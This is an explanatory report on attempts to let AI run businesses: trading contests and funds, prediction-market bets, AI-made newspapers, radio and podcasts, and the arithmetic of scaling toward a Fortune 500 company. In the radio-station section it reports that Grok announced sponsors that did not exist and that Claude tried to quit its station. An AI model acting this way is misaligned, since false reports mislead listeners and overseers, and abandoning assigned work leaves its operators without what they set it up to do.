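A fund's results are harder to interpret than a shop's. A café with ten customers a day is clearly failing, but a trader can double their money in a week through luck or lose money for a year despite being skilled. In public trials since late 2025, most AI traders have lost money. The claims of the most impressive gains come from founders of companies that build AI forecasters.

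### Trading is only one of the jobs

Somebody also has to raise money from investors, report to them, limit how much the fund can lose, and deal with regulators. An AI that turns $10,000 into $12,000 on a trading site has done none of this. In the United States, a firm that manages a $1 billion private fund generally has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and name a person as its chief compliance officer, so the firm would still need at least one human.

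Whether an AI-run fund counts as profitable also depends on whether the test measures the manager's profit or the investors'. Hedge fund managers usually charge a yearly percentage of the money they manage plus a share of any gains. At 1.5% a year, a $1 billion fund pays its manager $15 million even if the investors earn nothing. An AI that raised enough money could therefore run a very profitable management company even if it invested badly.

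### Trading contests

The public trials have mostly tested whether a model can pick trades.

| Trial | Starting money | What people chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies (October 18 to November 3, 2025) | $10,000 for each of 6 models | Coins, data, prompt, limit on borrowing | 2 of 6 made money |
| Alpha Arena, US tech stocks (two weeks from November 20, 2025) | $10,000 in each of 32 accounts | Stocks, prompts, four sets of rules | 6 of 32 made money |
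| Prediction Arena on Kalshi (January 12 to March 9, 2026) | $10,000 for each of 6 models | Markets, limit on each position | All lost 16% to 31% |
| DX Terminal Pro (February 26 to March 18, 2026) | 4,984 ether in 3,505 accounts | Tokens, plus each owner's settings and strategy | 16% made money |
| DXAP (from June 8, 2026) | Mostly $10,000 accounts of simulated money | Each owner's settings and strategy | Lost $217,000 in total by late July |

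The best-known example is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first round, the models traded perpetual futures, contracts for betting that a price will rise or fall, usually with leverage (borrowed money that magnifies gains and losses). Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes one trade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,300 in its account and took a $67,000 position betting that bitcoin would rise. The price rose by 2.75% over the next 16 hours, and Claude made about $1,840, or 18% of its account, before fees. If the price had fallen by the same percentage, Claude would have lost as much without the automatic stop it had set to limit losses.

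Claude lost 31% in the Alpha Arena round, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%, while GPT-5 lost 63%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports somewhat different balances, announced by Nof1's founder, which put Claude's loss at 42%. On either set of figures, the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30%. The round had no benchmark, such as holding bitcoin, so it's hard to say how much of the loss was due to the market.

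For the second round, Nof1 switched to tokens that track US technology stocks and ran eight models under four sets of rules. One set required strict limits on losses, another let the models see their rivals' balances, and a third allowed more leverage. The accounts lost about a third of their money overall, according to *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard.

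ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that the winner, Grok 4.20, gained 12% on average and made money under all four sets of rules. The other seven models made money in only 2 of their 28 accounts. Much of Grok's average gain came from one account that gained 35%, while its other three gained less than 5% on average.

No one interfered with the trades in either round, but Nof1's staff had made important choices beforehand. In early test runs, the models traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to require an exit plan for every trade and to encourage fewer, larger positions. At an ordinary fund, the head trader would set those rules. Several models also read a list of prices backwards, even when the prompt explained the order, until the staff reversed the list.

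### What thousands of agents did with their owners' money

The largest record comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), which studies two trading platforms built by the authors' own lab. On the first, DX Terminal Pro, agents traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies with their owners' real money. The agents made about 300,000 transactions in three weeks, and the median account lost half its value. Each swap cost 2.3%, so a cryptocurrency's price had to rise by 4.8% for an agent to buy and resell it without a loss.

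Fees explain less of the losses on the second platform, DXAP, where Barton and colleagues estimate that the agents would have lost $148,000 even without fees. In one week in August, 15% of the active agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The human figure is probably a little too high, because the sample included only people with at least $1,000 in their accounts, which left out those who had lost nearly everything. But the agents' results were also inflated, because the simulation filled their orders at the quoted price and charged them nothing for holding leveraged positions.

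The agents' most serious mistake was in how much they bet. They typically took positions worth five times the money they put up, whether the market was calm or volatile. The system forcibly closed 3.2% of positions because the agent had lost too much, and these accounted for 74% of the total lost on losing positions. Requiring agents to work out how far the price could fall before a forced closure didn't make them bet any less.

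Bet sizing seems to be a separate skill from predicting prices. In a trading game run by the investment firm Elm Wealth (2026), five expert traders were about as good as Claude and ChatGPT at guessing which way markets would move, and most of the traders also sized their bets sensibly. A conventional program could limit the size of an AI trader's bets. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market* (2025) concludes that developers should work on trend detection and risk controls before making their systems more complex.

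Barton and colleagues also found that programmers influenced the trades without meaning to, through their choice of what to show the agents. DXAP showed its agents the three coins that had risen most. The agents bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was similar but not on the list.

All of these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may well trade better. But when Barton and colleagues gave several leading models the same 416 trading situations, they found no clear difference in the quality of the models' decisions. A stronger model may not help much with trades that last only a few hours.

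### Forecasters on prediction markets

In a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The forecasting company FutureSearch explains that a price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance. If the true chance is 50%, a buyer makes 10 cents per contract on average. Trading these contracts should suit a language model better than guessing bitcoin's price in an hour, because it rewards reading and judgment.

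In the first large trial, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for eight weeks. The models could search the web and keep notes, and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. People chose the 29 groups of markets, kept each position below 15% of an account, and monitored the agents. The models lost 23% on average, and those that did more research did no better. An early version of Grok 4.20, which had just won Alpha Arena, lost at least 16%.

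The same models lost only 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves, though they traded there for just four weeks. Grok won 71% of the bets it held until the result was known. That win rate was not necessarily profitable, because someone who pays 80 cents for each contract has to win 80% of the time to break even.

By contrast, Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is about 57,000 times the original stake (the post rounds it up to 100,000), or almost a fivefold increase every month on average.

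Luck alone is an unlikely explanation if the figures are right. When prices are fair, every betting strategy breaks even on average, so none can have more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying its money 57,000-fold. A large exchange may have enough customers for one of them to do this by chance, and that customer is the one people would hear about. But Preseen also has some independent evidence of skill. Its AI came third in a forecasting tournament against top humans in spring 2026, and first in another tournament about finance. Partway through the next tournament, in the summer, it had fallen to about 40th.

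The blog's author, Scott Alexander, believes the founder. A statement from Kalshi could confirm the balance, and a list of the bets would show whether the money came from hundreds of small advantages or a few lucky wins. To count Preseen's account as an AI-run fund, a judge would also need to know whether a person chose the markets and the size of each bet.

### Funds that say AI makes the decisions

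Large investment firms use language models for research, drafting memos and detecting fraud, but generally keep a person in charge of trades, Business Standard reports. One exception is Intelligent Alpha, which has a fund driven by a language model. Its founder, Doug Clinton, says that the models have personalities someone has to manage, as with human analysts, and that telling a model about its bias can improve its results. If his staff do this regularly, people still supply some of the judgment.

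Intelligent Alpha also tests how well models predict company earnings. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT was right 68% of the time about the direction of earnings estimates. This skill doesn't necessarily make money, because if other investors expect the same good news, the share price will already reflect it.

FutureSearch told Alexander that its market-neutral portfolio was beating the stock market by 25%. The stock market is a poor benchmark for a portfolio designed not to follow it, and the usual comparison is with the interest on cash. If shares fell by 20%, a market-neutral fund that gained 5% would beat the market by 25 percentage points, although its investors might have earned almost as much from a savings account.

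### How long a record has to be

Investors often judge a fund by its Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = average yearly return above cash ÷ volatility

Volatility measures how much a fund's returns vary from year to year. A fund that beats cash by an average of 10% a year, with 10% volatility, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

The next question is whether the average could be due to luck. After one year, chance could easily have moved this fund's average by 10 percentage points. After four years, good and bad luck have partly canceled out, and the uncertainty falls to 10 ÷ √4, or 5 points. The t-statistic divides the average by this uncertainty, which gives a simple rule:

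t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

A t-statistic of 2 is a common standard of evidence. An unskilled trader would reach it by chance about 2.3% of the time. A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years to reach it, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen. A model would have needed a Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach it in the 17 days of Alpha Arena's first round.

Making many unrelated bets shortens the wait for evidence of skill, but checking the account more often doesn't. Suppose an AI buys contracts at 50 cents that really have a 55% chance of paying out. It makes 5 cents per contract on average, and a single result typically differs from that by about 50 cents. The AI would need about 400 independent bets to reach a t-statistic of 2. Alexander says that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so it could have good evidence of its skill within a month or two.

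Bets count as separate evidence only if they are independent. The AI agent Terminator2 notes in *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio* that AI agents on the play-money site Manifold mostly bet on the same AI and technology questions. If one event decides 50 of those bets, they provide little more evidence than a single bet.

The rule also fails for strategies that usually make a little and occasionally lose a lot. Suppose a fund beats cash by 1% in most months but has a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. It loses money on average, yet it has a 48% chance (0.98³⁶) of getting through three years without a bad month, and its Sharpe ratio would then look excellent. DXAP's agents lost most of their money on a few positions, which suggests that this is a realistic danger with AI traders. Anyone judging a fund should therefore examine its holdings as well as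 its returns.

### The best of 100 unskilled traders

Suppose 100 traders have no skill. After a year, each has a 2.3% chance of a t-statistic of at least 2, so the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. On average, the best of the 100 will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. With 10% volatility, that trader would have beaten cash by 25% and could show investors an excellent record. Over three months, the best trader's annualized Sharpe ratio would be about 5.

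If the judge picks the best of 100 records, the t-statistic has to be about 3.3 to keep the chance of mistaking luck for skill at 5%. Reaching that level takes much longer.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years to reach 2 (one fund, named in advance) | Years to reach 3.3 (best of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 44 |
| 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 |

In the middle of Alpha Arena's first round, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated traders who made random bets with similar leverage, and about 10% of them did as well as the best model. If six such traders bet independently, the chance that at least one does that well is about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). The market turned soon after the middle of the round, and DeepSeek lost nearly all of its gain. If the contest had ended a week earlier, the press would probably have reported that AI had beaten the market.

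Business Standard reports that the blog Flat Circle looked at 11 contests of this kind. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. Luck could easily produce this pattern. If eight models each had an independent 30% chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 94% of the time.

Terminator2's question is whether any AI agent will earn more than 10% on at least ten prediction markets by the end of 2026. Manifold's users gave this an 88% chance. The question has the same weakness, because with enough agents trying, some will succeed without skill. Terminator2 also judges the result and has bet on yes.

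A selection effect may also make AI trading look worse than it is. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects people whose AI trading strategies work to keep quiet about them. Public contests would then mostly show failures. This possibility is a good reason not to treat the contests as proof that AI can't trade, but it isn't evidence that AI can.

### Why good returns shrink as a fund grows

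An investor's own purchases push the price up. Suppose an AI correctly believes that a contract is worth 50 cents, and other traders offer 1,000 contracts at 40 cents, 1,000 more at 41, and so on up to 49. If the AI buys only the cheapest 1,000, it spends $400 and expects to make $100, a return of 25%. If it buys all 10,000, it spends $4,450 and expects to make $550, a return of 12%. No contracts are then left below 50 cents, so an AI with $1 million to invest would make no more on this trade than one with $5,000.

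Preseen seems to have reached this limit. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by 100,000 again, to $200 billion, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi.

Stock markets are far larger, but the same thing happens. A common rule of thumb is that the cost of moving the price, as a percentage of the amount traded, grows with the square root of that amount. Suppose a strategy would earn 10% a year above cash if trading cost nothing, and these costs take 1 percentage point when the fund has $10 million. At $1 billion, the fund is 100 times larger, so the costs take 10 points and leave no return above cash.

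| Fund size | Return above cash | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 9% | $0.9 million |
| $100 million | 6.8% | $6.8 million |
| $444 million | 3.3% | $14.8 million |
| $1 billion | 0% | $0 |

The fund earns the most with $444 million in assets, and every dollar it raises beyond that reduces its profit. A manager who charges a percentage of assets would still have a reason to keep raising money.

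Simulations often leave out trading costs or guess at them. These costs hurt some strategies much more than others, so a policy that trades every hour could rank first in a simulation without them and last once they are included. For this reason, *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) tested 12 trading policies on identical price histories under six sets of assumptions about how orders are filled.

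Competitors with the same AI also use up opportunities. DX Terminal Pro ran every account on the same Qwen model, and on one day in March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. An agent that buys last in such a rush pays a price the others have already pushed up. Preseen's founder said other people with similar AIs had begun competing for his bets. A fund with an ordinary subscription to a leading model therefore needs another advantage over its rivals, such as better data, cheaper trading or a better scaffold.

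### A record that would satisfy the $1 billion test

Nathan Young's test, in which an AI runs every function of a profitable $1 billion market-neutral hedge fund, needs a rule for how long the record must be. In a convincing attempt, the owners would name the fund publicly before it began trading, so that nobody could pick it later as the best of 100. If the fund started in January 2027 and the judge assessed it at the end of 2029, its three-year record would need a Sharpe ratio of at least 1.15 to reach a t-statistic of 2. At 10% volatility, the fund would have to beat cash by 11.5% a year, or about $115 million on $1 billion, after trading costs, fees and inference. If the judge instead chose the best of 100 AI funds, the winner would need a ratio of 1.9, or 19% a year above cash.

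The fund would have to manage $1 billion for the whole three years. Otherwise it could earn 40% a year on $10 million for two years, raise $1 billion, and lose 5% in the third. Its average yearly return would be 25%, but its investors would have made less than $10 million and then lost about $50 million.

A judge would also have to check that the fund was market-neutral by comparing its returns with the market's in good months and bad. If the fund usually moves half as much as the market, a year in which the market beats cash by 20% adds 10 percentage points to the fund's return that have nothing to do with skill. Three calm years might not reveal this exposure, so the fund should also show what it would have lost in past crashes.

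Most of the money should come from outside investors whom the AI persuaded, because raising money is one of the functions it must perform. The AI would also have to set its own risk limits, choose brokers and write the reports. Humans could sign contracts and serve as compliance officer, but a log would have to record every trade they blocked and every change they made to the prompt. DXAP showed that even the length of a list on the agent's screen can affect what it buys.

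A capable AI could easily fail this test, because a fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would have only about a 39% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2 within three years. The public evidence is also far from the required scale of $1 billion, since even Preseen's $2 million is only 0.2% of that.

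## Newspapers, radio and other media run by AI

A language model can write an article or a radio script for almost nothing, but a media outlet also has to choose subjects, check facts, build an audience, sell advertising or subscriptions, and answer for errors. If a town council announces that it will close a swimming pool, for example, a model can turn the press release into a readable article within a minute. It's harder to find out who wants to buy the land, persuade local people to pay for the story, and deal with a councillor's lawyer if the story is wrong.

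Since 2024, a newspaper, several radio stations and at least two podcast companies have put out material made mostly or entirely by AI. One of the podcasts became a hit, but a person chose its subject. The radio stations where AI agents made nearly all the decisions earned very little.

### Il Foglio's AI edition

For a month starting in March 2025, the Italian daily *Il Foglio* sold a four-page AI-written supplement with its normal edition every day. According to CJR's *The Experiment* (2025), its editor, Claudio Cerasa, gave ChatGPT instructions each morning and never polished the results. He dropped articles that had too many errors but left small errors in the rest to show readers what mistakes AI makes. Every article carried a note saying AI had written it.

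Cerasa did little editing but gave ChatGPT many assignments. He had it attack a best-selling book as ideologically as possible and denounce the idea of a robot-written newspaper in the style of a famously cantankerous columnist. His ideas probably did a lot to make the supplement entertaining. It isn't clear how much his staff helped. An AI-written article in Il Foglio (2025) describes the paper's journalists as asking the questions and supervising the answers, while Poynter (2025) found the paper's announcement vague about how it produced the supplement.

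Cerasa said newsstand sales rose by 60% on the first day. The Fix notes that the paper doesn't give figures to Italy's circulation auditor, and cites an estimate that it earned about €1.7 million from print sales in 2022. With roughly 300 issues a year, that is about €5,700 per issue, so a 60% rise would have brought in around an extra €3,400. Buyers also got the human-written paper, and many were presumably curious about the AI edition, so the rise is weak evidence that an AI newspaper could attract readers on its own.

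Cerasa considered the trial a success and planned a weekly AI section and occasional AI articles on subjects outside the expertise of his 22 staff, according to The News International's *Italian newspaper gives free rein to AI, admires its irony*. But he doesn't think AI can replace his journalists. He told CJR that a reporter might question an assignment or suggest a better one, which ChatGPT never did, and that ChatGPT had no instinct for finding hard-to-reach facts.

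### Off Radio Kraków's AI presenters

In October 2024, the Polish public broadcaster Radio Kraków relaunched its channel Off with three AI presenters. Notes from Poland (2024) reported that the broadcaster called it Poland's first radio station "created almost entirely by artificial intelligence". However, The Decoder's *Polish radio station ends AI presenter test after public backlash* says that human journalists wrote the content and AI supplied the voices. The relaunch therefore tested AI presenters while people still ran the station.

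The station had planned a three-month trial but ended it within a week. It had broadcast an invented interview with the poet Wisława Szymborska, who died in 2012. Her foundation had approved this, but many listeners were appalled. Mateusz Demski, one of about a dozen journalists the station had let go in August, started a petition against the AI presenters, and more than 23,000 people signed it. The editor-in-chief, Marcin Pulit, insisted that the journalists had lost their jobs because the audience was "close to zero", according to ABC News' *Polish radio station replaces journalists with AI 'presenters'*.

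The audience reportedly grew to about 8,000 during the trial, but some listeners surely tuned in because of the scandal. Taxpayers also supported the station, so the trial couldn't show whether AI presenters would bring in enough money to cover their cost.

### Four radio stations run by agents

Andon Labs gave AI much more control in its radio experiment. In December 2025 the company gave each of four models an internet radio station and $20, and told them to develop a personality and make a profit. The models could buy songs, plan the schedule, search the news, take listeners' calls and manage the money, according to Shimabukuro (2026). They also had to find their own sponsors.

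The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that only Gemini found a sponsor, a startup that paid $45 for a month of advertising. Grok announced sponsors that didn't exist. The four stations together took in a few hundred dollars and spent it all on more music, according to Watson's *«Unerträglich»: Das passiert, wenn KI einen Radiosender übernimmt*. Bug's *Može li umjetna inteligencija samostalno voditi radio stanicu?* reports that on one Saturday afternoon, Claude's station had 17 listeners and $1.80 in its account, while GPT's had two listeners and $53.

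Some of the broadcasts were terrible. Grok repeated the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days, or about 40,000 times. A human program director would have stopped it within the hour. Gemini used the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" in 99% of its broadcasts, also for 84 days. Claude focused heavily on a fatal shooting by a US immigration officer, spent the rest of its budget on protest songs, and tried to quit. GPT avoided these problems but still had hardly any listeners when Bug checked, so competent programming wasn't enough to build an audience.

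The stations' website labeled them "No human in the loop". That was roughly true of the daily programming, but Andon Labs set up automated messages urging Claude to continue and later replaced some of the models. It partly blamed an overly simple scaffold for the poor business results and moved the stations to the one it uses for its shop and café. Claude's station seems to have become more stable with a newer model, so the early broadcasts may not reflect what agents can do now.

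### Podcasts at a dollar an episode

Inception Point AI, an American company, tried to avoid needing a large audience by publishing many podcasts. At its height, it released 3,000 episodes a week with eight staff. Each episode cost about $1 to make and became profitable once 20 people listened, according to Semafor's *AI podcast company releases 3,000 episodes a week* (2025).

The company's chief executive, Jeanine Wright, explained the method in Podcast Business Journal's *Jeanine Wright*. The company names its shows after what people search for, so a podcast about whales is called "Whales". Within an hour of the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk, the company had published a show about him, and by her account it soon had three of the top five results for his name. Staff listened to new political shows before release but not to most other episodes. They couldn't have, because eight people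 listening for 40 hours a week would get through only 960 episodes if each lasted 20 minutes.

The break-even figure implies that each listener brought in about 5 cents. TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* put the network's lifetime downloads at 12 million, which would have earned $600,000 at that rate. Wright said the company had made more than 160,000 episodes, which would have cost $160,000 at $1 each. That leaves $440,000 for eight people over two years, or $27,500 per person per year, before any other expenses. The real numbers must differ, since the staff may have grown and not every download carried ads. But the company could easily lose money even if each episode made a profit.

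The company's catalog had reached 4,749 shows when Indicator examined it. By September 2026 only 300 were active, and the company was no longer trying to make money from them, according to Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026). Wright said some of the publicity had been "a PR strategy to get attention" but denied that the catalog itself was a stunt.

### A hit podcast about the Epstein files

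*The Epstein Files* is the best evidence so far that an AI-made show can attract a large audience. Adam Levy, an entrepreneur with no experience in journalism, launched the podcast in February 2026. Its two AI hosts discuss official documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It ranked first among Apple's new US shows in a February chart from the Associated Press (*Apple Podcasts*, 2026) and again in a March one.

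Levy chose the subject when millions of people were interested in it. Three of the ten shows in the February chart had "The Epstein Files" in their titles, so the subject must explain a lot of the podcast's success. An automated pipeline reads and compares the documents and writes the scripts, according to The Conversation. Levy seems to think human judgment still matters, since he said in Coinage's *One of the Top Podcasts of the Year Is Entirely AI Generated* that the winners would be people with better taste in choosing angles and stories.

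The Conversation objects that nobody is clearly responsible for what listeners hear. Someone the podcast libeled would probably sue Levy or his company. But listeners also expect a person to have checked the story, and a program that looks for connections among three million documents could easily link an innocent person to a crime.

### Who made the decisions

The last column is inferred from who owned or published each outlet, since none of these cases seems to have tested the question in court.

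| Outlet | Who chose the stories | Who could stop publication | Who was probably legally responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Il Foglio AI | The editor | The editor | The editor and publisher |
| Off Radio Kraków | Human journalists | The station's managers | The public broadcaster |
| Andon Labs' stations | The agents | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Inception Point | The company, guided by what people searched for | The company | The company |
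| *The Epstein Files* | Levy chose the case, and software wrote the episodes | Levy | Levy or his company |

A human could stop publication in every case, but only Andon Labs left the choice of subjects almost entirely to AI. Models may be much worse at choosing subjects than at writing about them. In HackerNoon's *The Future of News Broadcasting*, a programmer describes building an online AI radio show and letting the model discuss any subject. Without direction, the model tried to guess what he wanted to hear, and the first shows were generic and dull.

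### Rejecting one item in fifty

Suppose two outlets each produce 50 AI-written articles a week. At the first, the AI chooses the subjects, and a human editor reads every article and rejects one. At the second, the editor assigns all 50 subjects and publishes whatever the AI writes. A log of rejected articles would record one intervention a week at the first outlet and none at the second, even though the second editor decides everything the publication covers.

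An editor who rejects only the worst of 50 drafts barely changes their average quality. If five of the drafts are excellent, the rejection raises the excellent share from 10% to 10.2%. But it may keep the outlet in business. If one article in 500 contains a libel that would cost $100,000 in damages, an outlet that produces 2,600 articles a year would face roughly $500,000 in damages from about five uncaught libels.

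The owner could measure the second editor's contribution by letting the AI choose the subjects in randomly selected weeks and comparing new subscriptions in those weeks with the others. Cerasa did both editors' jobs at *Il Foglio*, so counting only the articles he dropped would greatly understate his role.

### How audience and revenue can mislead

A podcast download is counted when an app requests a file, whether or not anyone listens to it. By late February, Levy's podcast had more than 700,000 downloads from 97 episodes, according to *He built a hit podcast about the Epstein files. It’s entirely AI-generated* (2026). That is about 7,200 per episode. The show released two episodes a day, and many apps download new episodes automatically, so 7,200 people who received every episode could account for the total. By the same calculation, Inception Point averaged about 75 downloads per episode.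 Both could increase their downloads by releasing more episodes to the same audience.

Advertising technology makes it easier to earn money from large numbers of small shows. In June 2025 the podcast host Libsyn removed the minimum audience for its automatic ads (Libsyn, 2026), so even a tiny show can earn something. A person couldn't make a living from one show with 20 listeners, but software can make thousands of such shows.

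Automated traffic causes a similar problem for websites, because a program can load a page as easily as a reader can. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, one agent got 6,000 fake page views from a free offer. Paid subscriptions are harder to fake, though an owner could still buy some.

Novelty also wears off. Levy's podcast gained its first 700,000 downloads in about three weeks, but his whole network, which had added other shows, later got only 70,000 a week, according to The Now Podcast's *An AI-Generated Epstein Files Podcast Just Hit 3.5 Million Downloads*. That is a fall of about 70%, although the news about Epstein may have become less interesting. At Inception Point's 5 cents per download, the network would take in $3,500 a week. This might support one founder with low costs, but it is far less than a leading media company earns.

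*Il Foglio* had a different advantage. It had been publishing since 1996, so it already had readers and a place on newsstands. A new AI newspaper would have to pay for these or do without them.

A high ranking doesn't guarantee a profit. PodcastOne (2026), a podcast company with human hosts, reported that it ranked tenth among publishers on a list by the measurement firm Podtrac. It took in $46.0 million over nine months and lost $2.2 million. A test of whether AI can run a leading outlet profitably therefore has to measure both the outlet's rank and its profit after all costs.

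### A fair test of a top-ranked outlet

Whoever runs the test should choose the ranking before it starts. Wright called Inception Point probably the world's largest independent podcast company by number of shows. That may have been true, but having many shows doesn't mean having a large audience. Levy came first on a chart limited to new shows. His network's 70,000 downloads a week are about 300,000 a month, while the leading show in the research firm Podscribe's August ranking had about 95.4 million downloads and views, according to MeidasTouch Network's *MeidasTouch Podcast Ranks #1 Podcast in the Industry for Monthly Downloads* (2026). Podscribe also counts YouTube views, but that can hardly explain a roughly 300-fold difference.

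The rules must also define what counts as one outlet. Acast and Libsyn together ranked first among podcast publishers, ahead of Spotify, in Podscribe's November data, according to Podnews' *Acast+Libsyn is already #1 publisher, beating Spotify* (2026). If the test allowed outlets to be combined like this after the fact, the owner of 50 small AI outlets could reach the top ten by adding them together.

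The period should be long enough for curiosity to fade. A judge could ignore the first six months and use the average rank over the following year. The average would also prevent one major news event from deciding the result.

The human editor's powers need to be equally specific. One reasonable rule would let the editor block an article for legal reasons but not suggest subjects, rewrite text or choose among drafts. The editor would record every blocked article and the reason, and an independent panel could check whether any had actually been blocked for being boring.

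The number of published corrections is a bad measure of accuracy, because an outlet that never admits a mistake would have a perfect record. Independent checkers should examine a random sample of articles from the AI outlet and its rivals, report the errors they find, and record how quickly each outlet corrects them. If 2% of an outlet's articles contain a serious error, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one of those articles (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Comparing two outlets with similar error rates would take a much larger sample.

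Finally, the outlet should tell its audience about the AI from the first day, because an outlet that reached the top before disclosing its use of AI might not stay there. Radio Ink's *Edison* (2026) reports on a survey of podcast consumers in which AI host voices had the lowest approval of any use of AI tested, and 62% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat of a threat to podcasts' credibility. Wright says that very few of her company's listeners leave when a host discloses that it is an AI. Both could be true, because her figures cover only people who had already started an episode, and those who dislike AI hosts may never have chosen one.

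## Whether a large company could be run this way

No AI is known to have run a large company, so the evidence about whether one could is mostly indirect. It consists of arithmetic about scale, arguments about how such a company might work, and tests of AI on tasks that office workers do.

Fortune (2026) reports that a company needed at least $7.5 billion in revenue to make the 2026 Fortune 500, a yearly list of the largest US companies by revenue. That is 75,000 times the revenue of an online shop with $100,000 in yearly sales, so the shop would have to double its sales about 16 times to make the list.

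### Sixteen doublings

Together the 500 companies took in $21.0 trillion in revenue and employed 30.5 million people, which is about $689,000 per employee. The table uses that average to estimate how many people a company would employ at each stage.

| Doublings | Yearly sales | Employees at the Fortune 500 average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | Less than one |
| 4 | $1.6 million | 2 |
| 8 | $26 million | 37 |
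| 12 | $410 million | 590 |
| 16 | $6.6 billion | 9,500 |
| 16.2 | $7.5 billion | 10,900 |

The AI-run shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm appear to be near the top row.

Amazon covered most of this distance unusually fast. Its sales grew from about $500,000 in 1995 to $3.1 billion in 2001, and it then joined the list at No. 492. At that pace, a business with $100,000 in sales would need about eight years to reach the list, if the threshold keeps rising by 5% a year as it did in 2026. The used-car seller Carvana, which climbed more places than any other company in 2026, grew by 49%. At that rate, the same business would need about 32 years. Amazon also lost money in each of those early years and depended on investors and lenders, so an AI that copied its path would have to raise a lot of capital and, judged by profit, would look like a failure for years.

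An AI would have to manage all 16 doublings. If it had a 90% chance at each, given that it had managed the ones before, its chance of managing them all would be about 19%. Success at the early doublings would also be weak evidence that it could manage the later ones, because the work is different. A shop can often double its sales by advertising more, while a company going from $3.75 billion to $7.5 billion may have to buy a competitor or enter several countries.

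Revenue is also a flawed measure because some trading firms can count the full price of everything they sell as revenue. The cryptocurrency firm Galaxy Digital joined the Fortune 500 for the first time in 2026, at No. 76 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An AI that sold $20.5 million of assets a day and counted the full price would report $7.5 billion in revenue a year, even if it lost money on every trade. A test based on the Fortune 500 should therefore require a profit too. The company would also have to file financial statements with a government agency, as Fortune requires of every company on the list.

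### Founding a large company or taking one over

A board could skip all 16 doublings by putting an AI in charge of a company already on the list. The AI would start with well-known brands, contracts that bring in money for years, and staff who know what to do when an instruction makes no sense.

Those advantages could hide bad management for a long time. If an AI took over a company with $20 billion in revenue, and sales fell by 5% a year while the threshold rose by 5% a year, the company would stay on the list for nearly ten years. Keeping a place in the ranking is therefore weak evidence that an AI can manage a company, whereas reaching the ranking from $100,000 would be very strong evidence.

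A large company could run a much better test than either. A retailer with 1,000 stores could let an AI manage 100 of them, chosen at random, and compare their profits with the others' after a year or two. This would show whether the AI manages stores better than people do, though not whether it could decide what the whole company should become.

AI seems more likely to come to run a large company by taking over the management of an existing one, because boards can introduce AI managers gradually. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes many companies with a human board, some human workers and almost no human managers. In that scenario, cheap general-purpose robots replace most of the remaining human workers in physical jobs only in the late 2030s.

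### A company staffed by copies

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, makes the most ambitious case for AI-run companies. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines a company in which AIs do every job. He assumes the AIs can do almost anything a person can, and is only 25% sure that his description is roughly right.

Patel thinks people pay too much attention to how intelligent each AI will be and too little to the advantages AIs have because they are software. Google can't hire a thousand engineers as good as its best one, because they don't exist. If one AI were that good, Google could make a thousand copies of it, with all its skills and judgment, and pay only for the computing.

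Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on about 30,000 middle managers, who filter what he hears and may have goals of their own. Patel imagines replacing them all with copies of an AI version of Pichai, which would plan every product, review every software change and handle every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything the copies saw. A successful company could then expand into a new industry by copying itself, whereas human companies struggle to repeat their success in new industries because they can't duplicate their people.

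Copying is the most realistic part of this account, since anyone can already run many copies of the same model. Sharing knowledge among the copies is much further off. Today's agents keep most of what they learn in notes, and the agents running the San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café forgot important things even though each ran only one small business. Copies also don't necessarily supervise each other well, as Project Vend's lenient AI chief executive showed.

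Running such an AI could also be very expensive. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar. That is about three-quarters of the $132 billion profit that Google's parent company, Alphabet, made in 2025, according to Fortune. The spending would make sense only if the AI's decisions added more than $100 billion a year in value. Patel's more modest claim, that the right amount is above $1 billion, is much easier to believe.

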